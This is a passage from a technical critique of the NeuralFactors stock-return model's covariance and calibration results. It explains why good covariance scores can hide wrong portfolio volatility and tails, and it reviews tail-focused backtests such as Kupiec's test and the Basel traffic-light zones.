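|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralFactors, attention, all features | 0.181 | 1.756 | 0.282 | 2.226 |
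| NeuralFactors, LSTM, all features | 0.192 | 1.860 | 0.369 | 2.370 |
| NeuralFactors, attention, base features | 0.198 | 1.939 | 0.246 | 2.383 |
| NeuralFactors, LSTM, base features | 0.356 | 2.358 | 0.580 | 2.917 |
| 2023 model, all features | 0.225 | 2.261 | 0.332 | 2.720 |
| PPCA, 12 factors | 0.378 | 2.367 | 0.881 | 3.476 |

The attention versions of NeuralFactors beat the 2023 model and PPCA on both measures in both periods. The LSTM version with base features does worse than the 2023 model in all four comparisons.

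Gopal claims better covariance forecasts than GARCH, but the table has no row for GARCH. A GARCH model fitted to each stock separately produces no covariances to compare. Combining the GARCH volatilities with past correlations would be one way to get them, but the paper reports no such test.

Unlike the calibration errors, the covariance scores use only the 324 stocks that stayed in the index from 2014 to 2023. This leaves out companies that joined or left, whose returns may be harder to forecast.

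Gopal doesn't state how the measures are scaled, so it is also unclear how far even the best forecast is from the truth. If the MSE is a plain average over all 104,976 entries, a perfect forecast of normal returns would score about 0.0008 over 1,258 days. The best score, 0.181, is more than 200 times as high, so either the scaling is different or the forecasts have very large errors.

Among the four versions of NeuralFactors, better covariance scores did not go with better calibration. In the test period, the LSTM version with base features has the worst covariance scores and the lowest calibration errors. Across the four versions, the portfolio error falls each time the MSE rises, from 0.133 at an MSE of 0.246 to 0.038 at an MSE of 0.580. With only four versions, this could be a coincidence, but it makes it hard to treat the covariance scores as evidence that the portfolio's volatility was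 right.

### Could the tails produce an error of 0.360?

Gopal argued that, since NeuralFactors forecasts covariances better than its rivals, its calibration error "implies the tails have not been modeled completely". Taken literally, this explanation cannot account for the validation result, because a forecast that is wrong only beyond the 5% and 95% levels has a calibration error of at most 0.010 before sampling noise.

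The next table lists four forecasting mistakes that would each produce a portfolio error of about this size. In the first three, both the forecast and the portfolio's returns are normal. In the last, the forecast is normal with the right mean and volatility, but the returns follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The scores leave out sampling noise, which adds 0.013 on average.

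| Error in the portfolio forecast | Score | Days below the 1% quantile | Days below the 5% quantile | Days between the 25% and 75% quantiles | Days above the 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Volatility 40% too high | 0.34 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 65% | 0.06% |
| Volatility too low by the same factor | 0.34 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 37% | 4.8% |
| Mean 0.2 standard deviations too high | 0.37 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 49% | 0.6% |
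| Right mean and volatility, wrong shape | 0.37 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 67% | 1.4% |

A bias in the mean is the least plausible of these explanations on its own, because it would have to be about 50% a year for a portfolio with a daily volatility of 1%. A bias half as large could still account for about a quarter of the error, and a volatility forecast about a third too high would account for the rest.

The portfolio's losses would have exceeded the 1% value at risk about once in the five years if the forecast volatility was 40% too high, and about 60 times if it was too low by the same factor.

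NeuralFactors' portfolio forecast may have been too wide in 2014 to 2018, when markets were much calmer than in 2019 to 2023. GARCH's average log score for single stocks rose from 0.774 in the first period to 1.053 in the second. If GARCH fitted equally well in both, typical returns were about a third larger in the second. The distribution of NeuralFactors' factors never changes, so its sensitivities to them have to shrink in calm markets. If they shrank too little, the portfolio forecast would have been too wide in the first period and closer to the truth in the second. The portfolio error did fall, from 0.360 to 0.074, even though the second period includes the crash of March 2020. The 2023 model updates its factor distribution every day, and with the same features its portfolio error in the first period was only 0.078.

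In an abstract published by the Journal of Investment Management (JOIM, 2025), Jose Menchero of Bloomberg reports that traditional factor models of stock returns also tend to overstate factor risk. Menchero attributes this partly to noise in the estimated factor returns, which inflates their variance. The noise comes from the regressions used in those models, so this explanation may not apply to NeuralFactors, which learns the factor variances by maximising an approximate likelihood.

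### How a good covariance score can hide a wrong portfolio volatility

The covariance scores would hardly change if the forecast were wrong only about movements of the whole market, yet Gopal uses them as evidence that the forecast portfolio volatility is right.

In an equal-weighted portfolio of 324 stocks with equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the movement that all the stocks share accounts for 30% of the stocks' total variance but almost all of the portfolio's variance. If the forecast covariance matrix overstates the volatility of this shared movement by 40% and is otherwise right, the portfolio forecast has a calibration error of 0.34 before noise.

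Whitening rescales the returns in 324 perpendicular directions, each a weighted sum of the stocks, so that each should have a variance of 1. The shared movement is one of these directions, and its variance after whitening is 1/1.4² = 0.51. The other 323 variances are 1. The shortfall of 0.49 spreads evenly over the covariance matrix, which makes each entry wrong by 0.49/324 = 0.0015. Over 1,258 days, chance alone typically moves an off-diagonal entry by 0.028.

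The sum of squared differences leads to the same conclusion however the MSE is scaled. The error adds 0.49² = 0.24 to a sum that averages 84 for a perfect forecast of normal returns. But the market's whitened variance is too low, which reduces the sampling noise by about 0.25. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so on average the wrong forecast would score no worse than the perfect one.

A measure based on determinants does little better. The usual likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing a covariance matrix S with the identity is tr(S) − log det(S) − 324, where tr(S) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a perfect forecast, the statistic averages about 46 over 1,258 days, and the error in the market's volatility raises that average by 0.18.

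Overstating the market's volatility by 40% would also partly show up in the per-stock errors, because it makes each stock's forecast volatility about 14% too high. That gives an average per-stock error of about 0.066, including the floor. The main version of NeuralFactors had 0.110 in the validation period. An error in the market's volatility could therefore account for its whole portfolio error and about half of its per-stock error above the floor. The rest would come from errors in individual stocks' forecasts.

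The joint log score, which Gopal used to choose between versions, is just as insensitive. Overstating volatility by 40% in one direction, such as that of a portfolio, worsens the score by an average of log 1.4 + ½(1/1.4² − 1) = 0.092 a day. Gopal divides the joint score by the number of stocks, so with 500 stocks the loss is less than 0.0002. By comparison, the main version beat the 2023 model with the same features by 0.064. Getting the portfolio's volatility right therefore does very little to improve the score when a model is tuned this way.

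Without whitening, the same mistake would be obvious. The shared movement has 97.9 times the variance of a single stock, so overstating that variance by 96% (1.4² is 1.96) would produce a squared error nearly 100 times as large as the sampling noise. But an unwhitened comparison can miss errors in directions with little variance. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) gives an example using a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. When the model was trained on S&P 500 returns, the covariance matrix of its generated data quickly approached the historical one, as measured by mean squared error. During the first half of training, though, the minimum-variance portfolios calculated from the generated data did not resemble those calculated from real returns. The paper also proves that equal errors in different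 directions can affect the portfolio differently.

PanelGP is a more direct example of a model with useful covariances but wrong variances. With annual re-estimation, its minimum-variance portfolios had an annual volatility of 12.3%, compared with 13.2% for those of an established model whose factor sensitivities are linear functions of company characteristics. Yet the forecast variances were too close together. Errors were larger than forecast for the riskiest stocks and months, and smaller for the safest stocks. Ruglioni and Filipovic attribute this mainly to a component of the variance that is the same for all stocks in a given month, a problem that better tails would not fix.

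### The best case for the tail explanation

Gopal's inference is stronger if "tails" means the shape of the distribution in general. If a forecast has the right mean and variance for the portfolio, any remaining miscalibration must come from its shape, meaning skew, kurtosis and higher moments. The last row of the table of errors shows that shape alone could produce the whole 0.360. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has so much of its variance in rare extreme returns that a normal distribution with the same variance is far too wide in the middle.

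This reading assumes that the covariance forecasts are right, but the covariance scores show only that they are better than the rivals' forecasts. It also requires a very large error in the shape of the distribution. With four degrees of freedom instead of three, the score is 0.13, about a third of NeuralFactors' score. NeuralFactors' forecasts already have heavier tails than the normal distribution, although adding up many independent factors brings the portfolio's distribution closer to normal.

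Tepelyan isolates the effect of the forecast distribution's shape for single stocks. The best model in the study forecasts one-minute price changes with a Student's t distribution. Replacing that distribution with a normal one of the same mean and variance raised the calibration error for all stocks pooled from 0.001 to 0.015 in the test period. The validation set alone has over a million forecasts, so such differences are easier to detect than they would be for one portfolio over five years. The effect was clear but small. In a daily portfolio forecast, an error of that size would add about as much to the score as chance does.

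Heavy tails matter for single stocks. When Gopal gave the stock-specific noise a normal distribution, the joint log score worsened from 0.324 to 0.434. Giving the factors a normal distribution worsened it only to 0.326, but this loss looks small because the score is divided by the number of stocks. For all 500 stocks together, the loss is about 0.8 a day, nearly nine times the loss from getting the market's volatility wrong by 40%, so the factors' tails may still matter for a portfolio.

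### Plots that would decide

A histogram of the portfolio's PIT values for 2014 to 2018 would rule out some of these explanations. But a hump in the middle could come from either a forecast volatility that was too high or a forecast distribution with the wrong shape, and 20 bins would barely distinguish the two, since they differ mainly in the extremes.

A quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot would distinguish them. One converts each PIT value u into the normal score Φ⁻¹(u), sorts the scores, and plots them against the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. A calibrated forecast gives points close to the diagonal. If returns are normal and the forecast volatility is 40% too high, the points follow a straight line with a slope of 1/1.4, or 0.71. A biased mean shifts the line without changing its slope. With the t distribution from the table, the slope is about 0.63 in the middle, but the line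 steepens towards both ends and crosses the diagonal. The lowest 0.1% of returns would be at least 5.9 forecast standard deviations below the mean, whereas a normal forecast implies 3.1.

Tepelyan and Gopal published a Q–Q plot of their model's portfolio forecasts and a chart of the portfolio's returns against the forecast's 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The NeuralFactors paper has neither. Anyone with the 1,258 daily PIT values behind its calibration error of 0.360 could explain that error without retraining the model.

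Multiplying all the forecast volatilities by one constant would be a less reliable check, because narrowing a normal forecast of heavy-tailed returns also sharply lowers the calibration error.

A further plot would show the standard deviation of the normal scores for each month. If the volatility forecast was too high throughout, the monthly values would stay near 0.71. If it reacted too slowly to changes in volatility, they would be below 1 in calm months and above 1 in turbulent ones. Pooling these calm and turbulent months gives a Q–Q plot that looks heavy-tailed, even when returns within each month are normal.

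*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* includes a test for correlation between PIT values up to four days apart. The test mainly detects runs of returns above or below the forecast median when applied to the PIT values themselves. It can detect a volatility forecast that reacts too slowly if applied instead to the squared distances of the PIT values from 0.5, which are large on turbulent days whether the market rises or falls.

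## Why a good covariance forecast can have wrong tails

A model with a perfect covariance forecast can still give the wrong probability that a stock or a portfolio loses three or five times its daily volatility in a day, because variances and covariances do not determine the tails.

### One variance, two shapes

In the earlier example, the stock's returns follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, while the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. The table shows how often returns fall below the forecast's quantiles, and how many such days to expect in a five-year test of 1,258 days.

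| Forecast quantile | Share of returns below it | Days implied by the forecast | Actual days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.7% | 315 | 248 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 126 | 91 |
| 5% | 4.0% | 63 | 51 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 31 | 32 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 13 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The normal forecast overstates the frequency of moderate losses and understates that of extreme ones. The error changes sign near the 2.5% quantile, so the forecast's 95% interval contains almost exactly 95% of returns, and someone who checked only that interval would find nothing wrong. The forecast also understates the size of the worst losses. Losses beyond the 1% value at risk average 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 under the forecast. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, that is an average loss of 6.6% instead of 5.3%.

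The forecast's calibration error is about 0.13, mostly because there are more calm days than the forecast implies. The largest gaps, 5.3 percentage points, are at the 25% and 75% levels.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2010), in *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical*, describe a mechanism that produces such tails. Let the return be σε, where ε is a standard normal variable and σ is a volatility drawn independently at random each day. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution, and here it equals

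3 × (E[σ⁴]/E[σ²]² − 1),

which is positive whenever σ varies. One particular distribution of σ² gives Student's t, with an excess kurtosis of 6 for five degrees of freedom and an infinite one for four. Heavy tails can therefore arise simply because the forecaster does not know the next day's volatility.

### Changing the shape but not the volatility forecast

Tepelyan replaced Student's t forecasts of one-minute price changes with normal forecasts that had the same mean and variance. In the validation period (1,021 stocks over 63 days), the calibration error rose from 0.0003 to 0.020, and the average log score worsened by 0.028. Tepelyan cautions that the normal version was not tuned separately, but this matters little because the comparison is meant to hold the variance fixed.

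A normal forecast would also have a calibration error of 0.020 if returns followed a Student's t distribution with the same variance and about eight degrees of freedom. About 1.4% of returns would then fall below the forecast's 1% quantile and 0.37% below its 0.1% quantile. A forecast with a small calibration error can therefore understate the frequency of very large losses by a factor of nearly four. The comparison is rough because the network uses different degrees of freedom for each forecast.

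Zhao and Qiao (2026), in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, made a similar comparison for eight stock indexes, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225. They forecast each day's volatility, measured by the range between the highest and lowest price, and multiplied it by a constant to get the value at risk for the return from open to close. They took one set of constants from the normal distribution and another from each market's own returns from March 2013 to August 2022, divided by the average volatility of the previous 22 trading days. The test ran from September 2022 to September 2026.

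When the one-day-ahead quantiles of their main model were computed with the normal constants, returns fell below the 1% quantile on 2.6% of days and below the 5% quantile on 6.9%. The excess at the 5% level suggests that the volatility forecast was too low, because heavy tails alone would tend to reduce that share. If returns were normal, a share of 6.9% would mean that true volatility was 11% above the forecast, and about 1.8% of returns would fall below the 1% quantile. That explains only half of the excess at the 1% level. If returns instead followed a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the volatility forecast were low enough to produce the same 6.9%, then 3.0% would fall below the 1% quantile. The actual 2.6% lies between the two, which suggests that both the volatility forecast and the assumed normal shape were wrong.

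The historical constants overcorrected, with 0.5% of returns below the 1% quantile and 3.4% below the 5% quantile. Heavier tails at an unchanged variance would have moved the 5% quantile closer to zero, from 1.64 to 1.51 standard deviations with four degrees of freedom. But the number of days below it halved, so the constants must have raised the scale as well. One likely reason is that Zhao and Qiao estimated the constants with a 22-day average volatility, which reacts more slowly than the forecasts they applied the constants to.

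The choice of constants mattered more than the choice of volatility model. Zhao and Qiao scored the value at risk together with the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond it. At the 1% level and one day ahead, the historical constants improved the score of their main model, a neural network, from 1.23 to 1.02. Replacing a simple regression on past volatility with the neural network improved the score by less than 0.04 under either set of constants. Since a stock index is a portfolio, the result also shows that averaging over many stocks does not make returns normal.

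### What averaging does to heavy tails

Averaging does thin the tails when their causes are independent. For a sum of independent variables, the variances add up, and so do the fourth cumulants, where a variable's fourth cumulant is its excess kurtosis times its squared variance. Dividing the total fourth cumulant by the squared total variance gives

excess kurtosis of the sum = Σₖ wₖ² κₖ,

where κₖ is the excess kurtosis of variable k and wₖ is its share of the total variance. Because the shares are squared, many small contributions count for little. If 64 independent factors contribute equally to a portfolio's variance and each has an excess kurtosis of 6, the portfolio's is only 6/64, or 0.09. If one of them contributes half of the variance, it is 1.5, and if one contributes 90%, it is 4.9.

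When the same random volatility multiplies every stock's return, the portfolio return is that volatility times an average of normal variables. Its distribution therefore has the same shape as each stock's, however many stocks the portfolio holds.

The next table applies this to 500 stocks with equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Shared factors account for 30% of each stock's variance and 99.5% of the equal-weighted portfolio's. In each of the first three rows, the named source has heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 6, and everything else is normal. In the last row, the random volatility gives every return an excess kurtosis of 6.

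| Source of the heavy tails | Excess kurtosis, single stock | Excess kurtosis, portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-specific noise | 2.9 | 0.00 |
| One shared factor | 0.54 | 5.9 |
| 64 equal and independent shared factors | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Random volatility common to all returns | 6 | 6 |

Heavy-tailed noise affects single stocks but disappears from the portfolio, while a heavy-tailed market factor mainly affects the portfolio. Only the common random volatility affects both equally. A model that gives the noise heavy tails can therefore describe the tails of every stock well and still produce an almost normal portfolio forecast. If the true portfolio return follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, 1.5% of returns fall below the 1% quantile of a normal forecast with the same variance, and 0.5% fall below its 0.1% quantile. A model with 64 equal factors would put those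 shares at about 1.1% and 0.13%.

This error can occur in NeuralFactors because its 64 factors are independent and their distribution never changes. Gopal chose the number of factors by the joint log score in the validation period. The score improved from 0.366 with eight factors to 0.324 with 64, then worsened slightly with 128. How thin the portfolio's tails become depends on whether one factor dominates the portfolio's variance, but Gopal does not report each factor's share of that variance.

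The fixed distribution causes a second problem. The network sets the stocks' sensitivities to the factors the evening before, and the model has no single variable for unexpected news that then doubles the size of all market movements. The model can produce such a day only if most of the 64 factors happen to take unusually large values at once.

In real data, large moves in different factors tend to fall on the same days. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2013), in *A nested factor model for non-linear dependences in stock returns*, extracted ten factors from the returns of S&P 500 stocks. The average correlation between the factors was about 0.0001, yet their absolute values were clearly correlated. The strongest common pattern in their volatilities was three to five times as strong as the next, and from 2000 to 2009 it affected all ten factors about equally. Kapadia, Linn and Paye (2023), in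 *One Vol to Rule Them All*, likewise found a common component in the volatilities of a wide range of equity factors, even when the factors were uncorrelated. Including this component improved their forecasts of each factor's volatility.

These findings contradict the assumption of independent factors with constant volatility, but they are weaker evidence against NeuralFactors' next-day forecasts. Turbulence often lasts for weeks, and once it has begun, the network can raise all the sensitivities. The tails of NeuralFactors' forecast should reflect only the part of the shared movement that it could not predict. The 2013 model has no dynamics, so it does not separate that part from the rest.

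### Joint crashes that correlations do not show

Two joint distributions can have the same variances and correlations but differ greatly in how often stocks crash together. Statisticians measure this with tail dependence, the probability that one stock's return falls below a low quantile, given that another stock's return has fallen below its own quantile at the same level. The coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the quantile level approaches zero. For jointly normal returns, the limit is zero at any correlation below 1. The table compares two stocks with a correlation of 0.3 under a joint normal distribution and under a joint Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

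| Level | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Limit | 0% | 16% |

When one stock has a 1-in-100 loss, the other is more than three times as likely to have one too under Student's t. For 1-in-1,000 losses, the ratio is above 11. The cause is again shared random volatility, because an extreme loss in one stock is a sign that volatility is high for both.

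A model can forecast each stock and the correlations between stocks correctly but still make joint crashes too rare. Its portfolio forecast then understates large losses. Neither tests of the single-stock forecasts nor a comparison of covariance matrices can detect this error.

Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, worked out what a factor model implies. Let a stock's return be βY + ε, where Y is the market factor and ε is independent noise. If Y is normal, the stock and the market have no tail dependence, whatever the distribution of the noise. If Y and ε both follow Student's t distributions with ν degrees of freedom, with scales of 1 and σ, the coefficient is

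λ = 1/(1 + (σ/β)^ν).

The formula follows from how heavy-tailed variables add up. A very large loss almost always comes from one source rather than two moderately large losses at once. Far out in the tail, the market term causes a loss of a given size with probability proportional to β^ν, and the noise does so with probability proportional to σ^ν. The market's share of extreme losses is therefore β^ν/(β^ν + σ^ν). When the market accounts for 30% of a stock's variance and ν is 4, this share is 16%. The tail dependence between two such stocks is also 16%, because only the market can cause extreme losses in both at once.

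Tail dependence is much weaker when a model has many independent factors. If 64 equal factors replace the single market factor and together still account for 30% of the variance, each is so small that the noise causes nearly all of a stock's extreme losses. The coefficient of tail dependence between two stocks falls from 16% to 0.3%, although their correlation is still 0.3. NeuralFactors gives each factor and each stock's noise its own degrees of freedom. If the noise has fewer degrees of freedom than every factor, the coefficient is zero. These coefficients are limits for increasingly extreme losses. At the 1% level the dependence would be higher, since a correlation of 0.3 produces 5.6% even for normal variables.

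Malevergne and Sornette compared their estimates with daily returns of New York Stock Exchange stocks from 1962 to 2000. The predicted coefficients agreed well with the share of the market's ten largest losses that coincided with large losses in the stocks. There was some bias, which Malevergne and Sornette linked to the crash of October 1987. *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies* (2011) examined pairs of S&P 500 stocks over four years and found that a normal dependence structure systematically underestimated joint large losses.

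The joint Student's t distribution overstates tail dependence for some pairs. With four degrees of freedom, it implies a coefficient of tail dependence of 8% even for two uncorrelated stocks. In a 2010 study, Chicheportiche and Bouchaud tested such models on the daily returns of 1,500 US stocks from 1995 to 2009. Student's t described strongly correlated pairs well, but weakly correlated pairs looked closer to normal, and the dependence between the sizes of their moves almost vanished as the correlation did. They concluded that a model with one random volatility shared by all stocks is too simple. They also found that joint falls were usually more common than joint rises, which neither the normal nor the symmetric Student's t distribution can reproduce.

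The normal model did reasonably well when the average correlation was low, and Student's t did better when it was high. The average correlation rose from about 0.1 in the mid-1990s to about 0.5 in the 2008 crisis. A model with normal dependence may therefore pass a test in calm years and fail when stocks begin to move together.

### Volatility that changes faster than its forecast

A model's variance forecast can also be right on average but wrong on most days. Suppose returns are normal given the day's true volatility, but the forecast volatility is randomly too high or too low, typically by about 25%. If the forecast variance is still right on average, about 1.3% of returns fall below the normal forecast's 1% quantile and 0.30% fall below its 0.1% quantile. The calibration error rises by only about 0.013, which is as much as chance adds over 1,258 days.

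The more irregularly volatility moves, the harder it is for a forecast to follow. Zarhali, Aubrun and colleagues (2025), in *A Nested Factor Model for Equity Markets*, measure this irregularity with the Hurst exponent H. In their model, the expected squared change in the logarithm of volatility over t days is proportional to t^(2H). For an ordinary random walk, H is 0.5, and the expected squared change over one day is 5% of that over 20 days. Their value of H for the market's volatility is 0.11, which raises this share to 52%. Volatility can therefore make much of its typical monthly change in a single day, too quickly for a forecast based on an average of recent weeks.

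Single stocks are worse in this respect. In daily data from 2013 to 2023, exponents were near 0 for 503 stocks and about 0.1 for 49 indexes. Zarhali and colleagues explain the difference by splitting volatility into a shared part and a rougher, stock-specific part that averages out in an index. If they are right, missed changes in volatility should harm forecasts for single stocks more than forecasts for a broad portfolio. Missed changes in the shared part harm both, and in the 25% example the portfolio would have the same excess of large losses as each stock.

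Volatility can also become harder to forecast over time. In Tepelyan's study, the typical error of the variance forecasts was 29% larger in the test period than in the validation period. Tepelyan attributes this to a rise in the volatility of volatility, but more than half of the increase may reflect a higher level of volatility, because the mean squared error of the price forecasts rose too, by 16%.

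### Stock-specific volatilities that rise together

Factor models usually treat each stock's noise as independent of every other's, but noise terms can be uncorrelated and still become large on the same days. In *The Common Factor in Idiosyncratic Volatility*, Herskovic, Kelly and colleagues studied more than 20,000 US stocks from 1926 to 2010. For each year, they removed the common factors from daily returns and measured the volatility of what remained. A single factor explained 35% of the variation over time in these stock-specific volatilities. Missing return factors could not account for this shared movement, since it persisted after they removed up to ten principal components and the remaining returns were virtually uncorrelated.

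Annual figures mostly capture slow changes, which a model that updates each stock's noise scale daily can follow. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2013) linked stock-specific volatilities to the market's on a daily scale. The dominant volatility pattern moved both, but its effect on the stock-specific part averaged 79% of its effect on the market factor in 2000 to 2004, 49% in 2005 to 2009 and 40% in 2009 to 2012.

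An unforeseen rise in these volatilities hurts the forecasts for single stocks but barely affects the forecast for a broad portfolio. In the example with 500 stocks and a correlation of 0.3, suppose every stock's noise volatility doubles overnight. Each stock's total volatility rises by 76%, and if returns are normal, about 47 stocks fall below their 1% quantiles the next day instead of the usual five. The equal-weighted portfolio's volatility rises by only 0.7%, so its return is unlikely to look unusual. The variance of returns across stocks roughly quadruples, so it would reveal the change immediately.

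The protection depends on how diversified the portfolio is and how much of its risk comes from the market. In an equal-weighted portfolio of ten such stocks, the same doubling raises volatility by 25%. In a portfolio with 250 stocks held long and 250 sold short in equal amounts, the market risk cancels and only the noise remains, so its volatility doubles.

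## Tests that look at the tails

The most direct check of a forecast's tail is to count exceedances of the value at risk (VaR). For a 1% VaR, these are the days with a PIT value below 0.01. A correct forecast has about 10 exceedances in 1,008 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

### Counting exceedances

In 1995 Paul Kupiec proposed a likelihood-ratio test for this count. If x of N days are exceedances and the forecast gives them a probability of p, the statistic is

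LR = 2 [ x ln(x/(Np)) + (N − x) ln((N − x)/(N(1 − p))) ].

The test compares how likely the number of exceedances is at the observed rate, x/N, with how likely it is at the stated rate, p. If the forecast is correct and the test covers many days, the statistic is above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 1,008 days and p = 1%, this cutoff rejects a forecast that has four or fewer exceedances or at least 17. The table gives the probability of rejection if days are independent.

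| True share of days below the 1% quantile | Rejected in 250 days | Rejected in 1,008 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (correct forecast) | 9% | 6% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 35% |
| 2.0% | 24% | 79% |
| 3.0% | 63% | Over 99% |

The earlier normal forecast, applied to t-distributed returns with four degrees of freedom, has a true exceedance rate of 1.5%. It passes about two-thirds of four-year tests, and a test would need about 3,500 days, or 14 years, to have an 80% chance of rejecting it. The one-year test also rejects 9% of correct forecasts, mostly because it rejects any forecast with no exceedances that year.

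Pooling single stocks gives a far more powerful test than a portfolio's single series. Over 1,008 days, 500 stocks should have 5,040 exceedances, a rate of 1%. If their returns are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of that rate is about 0.07 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.5% would be about seven standard errors too high. Under a joint Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, stocks crash together more often and the standard error rises to about 0.13 points, but a 1.5% rate would still be nearly four standard errors too high. However, errors in different stocks can cancel, as they can in the pooled calibration error, and the pooled count doesn't measure the calibration of the portfolio's forecasts.

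### Clustered exceedances

Kupiec's test does not account for the order of the days. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. It estimates one exceedance probability for days that follow an exceedance and another for all other days, then compares the likelihood of this model with that of a model with a single probability. The likelihood-ratio statistic also has a 5% critical value of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the number and clustering of exceedances, with a 5% critical value of 5.99.

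Suppose ten exceedances occur in 1,008 days. If two fall on consecutive days, the clustering statistic is 3.0, which is not significant. With two such pairs, it is 9.0. But if all ten occur on every second day within a single month, the statistic is only 0.2, because no exceedance directly follows another.

The dynamic quantile test, which Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli published in 2004, would detect that pattern. Let Hₜ be 1 − p on an exceedance day and −p on any other day. If the forecast is right, Hₜ has a mean of zero whatever happened before. The test regresses Hₜ on a constant, on its own values over the previous four days and often on the day's VaR forecast. If H is the column of these values and X the matrix of regressors, the statistic is

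H′X(X′X)⁻¹X′H / (p(1 − p)),

which has approximately a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are regressors. Including the VaR forecast shows whether exceedances are too frequent when the forecast risk is low, for example. The test still ignores the size of the losses, and it cannot detect dependence on anything left out of the regression.

The statistic's approximate distribution is also unreliable when exceedances are rare. Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, simulated tests over 750 days and found that regressing on past exceedances led to far too many rejections of correct forecasts. The statistic is undefined if the sample has no exceedances. They had better results with the regressor |2u − 1|⁴, where u is a past PIT value. This regressor is large after an extreme return in either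 direction and requires no exceedances. With the last four days' values as regressors, their test rejected 6.7% of correct forecasts. It rejected 32.6% of forecasts whose PIT values were uniform but clustered, as happens when forecasts ignore changes in volatility, compared with only 10.8% for the same test without regressors.

### What the Basel rules require

Bank supervisors use the simplest of these tests. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, requires a bank to compare its 1% VaR for all trading with the last 250 days of profits and losses. The bank counts exceedances once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the larger count applies. Up to four exceedances put the bank in the green zone, with a capital multiplier of 1.5. Five to nine put it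 in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind these limits. A correct model has five or more exceedances in 10.8% of years, while a model with a true exceedance rate of 2% stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. There is an amber zone because no single threshold makes both errors rare.

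An individual trading desk loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceedances of the 1% VaR or more than 30 of the 2.5% VaR within 12 months. This is a lenient standard. According to the binomial probabilities in the Basel Committee's guidance, a desk with a true exceedance rate of 3% stays within the limit of 12 in 96% of years, and a desk with a true rate of 5% stays within it in about half.

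### Giving the tails more weight

Exceedance tests use one probability level and discard the rest of the distribution. The calibration error uses 100 levels, from 1% to 100%, but barely registers the tails. The Anderson–Darling statistic, A², is a compromise that divides each squared gap by p(1 − p). This is impossible at the 100% level, where p(1 − p) is zero, but the gap there is always zero too. On the other 99 levels, the weighted score is

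Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)² / (pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), with pⱼ running from 0.01 to 0.99.

A perfect forecast has an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/N, so each of the 99 levels adds 1/N to its expected weighted score, for a total of 99/N. The 5% critical value from the standard tables for A² is about 249/N. Over 1,258 days, the expected score is 0.079 and the critical value is about 0.20.

The weights matter most for the earlier forecast that is accurate in the middle of the distribution but has the worst possible tails. The weighted score takes about 300 days on average to reach its critical value, compared with about 4,900 for the ordinary score.

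Tail-weighted tests also help with the earlier example of a modeller who narrows a normal forecast of heavy-tailed returns by 15%. The narrowed forecast usually passes a five-year test based on the ordinary score. Its weighted score is 0.17 before sampling noise, half of it from levels below 5% or above 95%. Noise raises the average to 0.25, which is above the critical value. But the original, wider forecast has a weighted score of 0.80 because it fits the middle badly. Choosing between the two by weighted score would therefore still favour the narrowed forecast, which understates large losses more.

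A² itself uses every level between 0 and 1. With the PIT values sorted as u₁ ≤ … ≤ u_N, it is

A² = −N − (1/N) Σᵢ (2i − 1)[ln uᵢ + ln(1 − u_{N+1−i})].

A single PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 makes this infinite. That happens with simulated forecasts whenever the actual return falls outside the range of the draws, so it is better to count half a draw on each side or use many more draws.

Jeremy Berkowitz's 2001 test ignores the middle altogether. It uses the same normal scores as a Q–Q plot, x = Φ⁻¹(u), which are standard normal if the forecast is right. To test the lower 5%, one keeps every score below c = Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645 and records only that the others are above c. One then fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ by maximising the censored log-likelihood

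Σ_{x<c} [ln φ((x − μ)/σ) − ln σ] + m ln[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)],

where φ is the standard normal density and m is the number of scores above c. Twice the gain over μ = 0 and σ = 1 has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Unlike a count, this test responds to how far losses go beyond the threshold. It ignores their order, however, and it has little power against errors that a change in μ and σ cannot imitate.

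Gordy and McNeil place Kupiec's test, the dynamic quantile test and Berkowitz's test in one family, which they call spectral. For the lower tail, one chooses weights g(u) for the probability levels of interest and gives each day the value

W = ∫ g(u) 1{PIT ≤ u} du,

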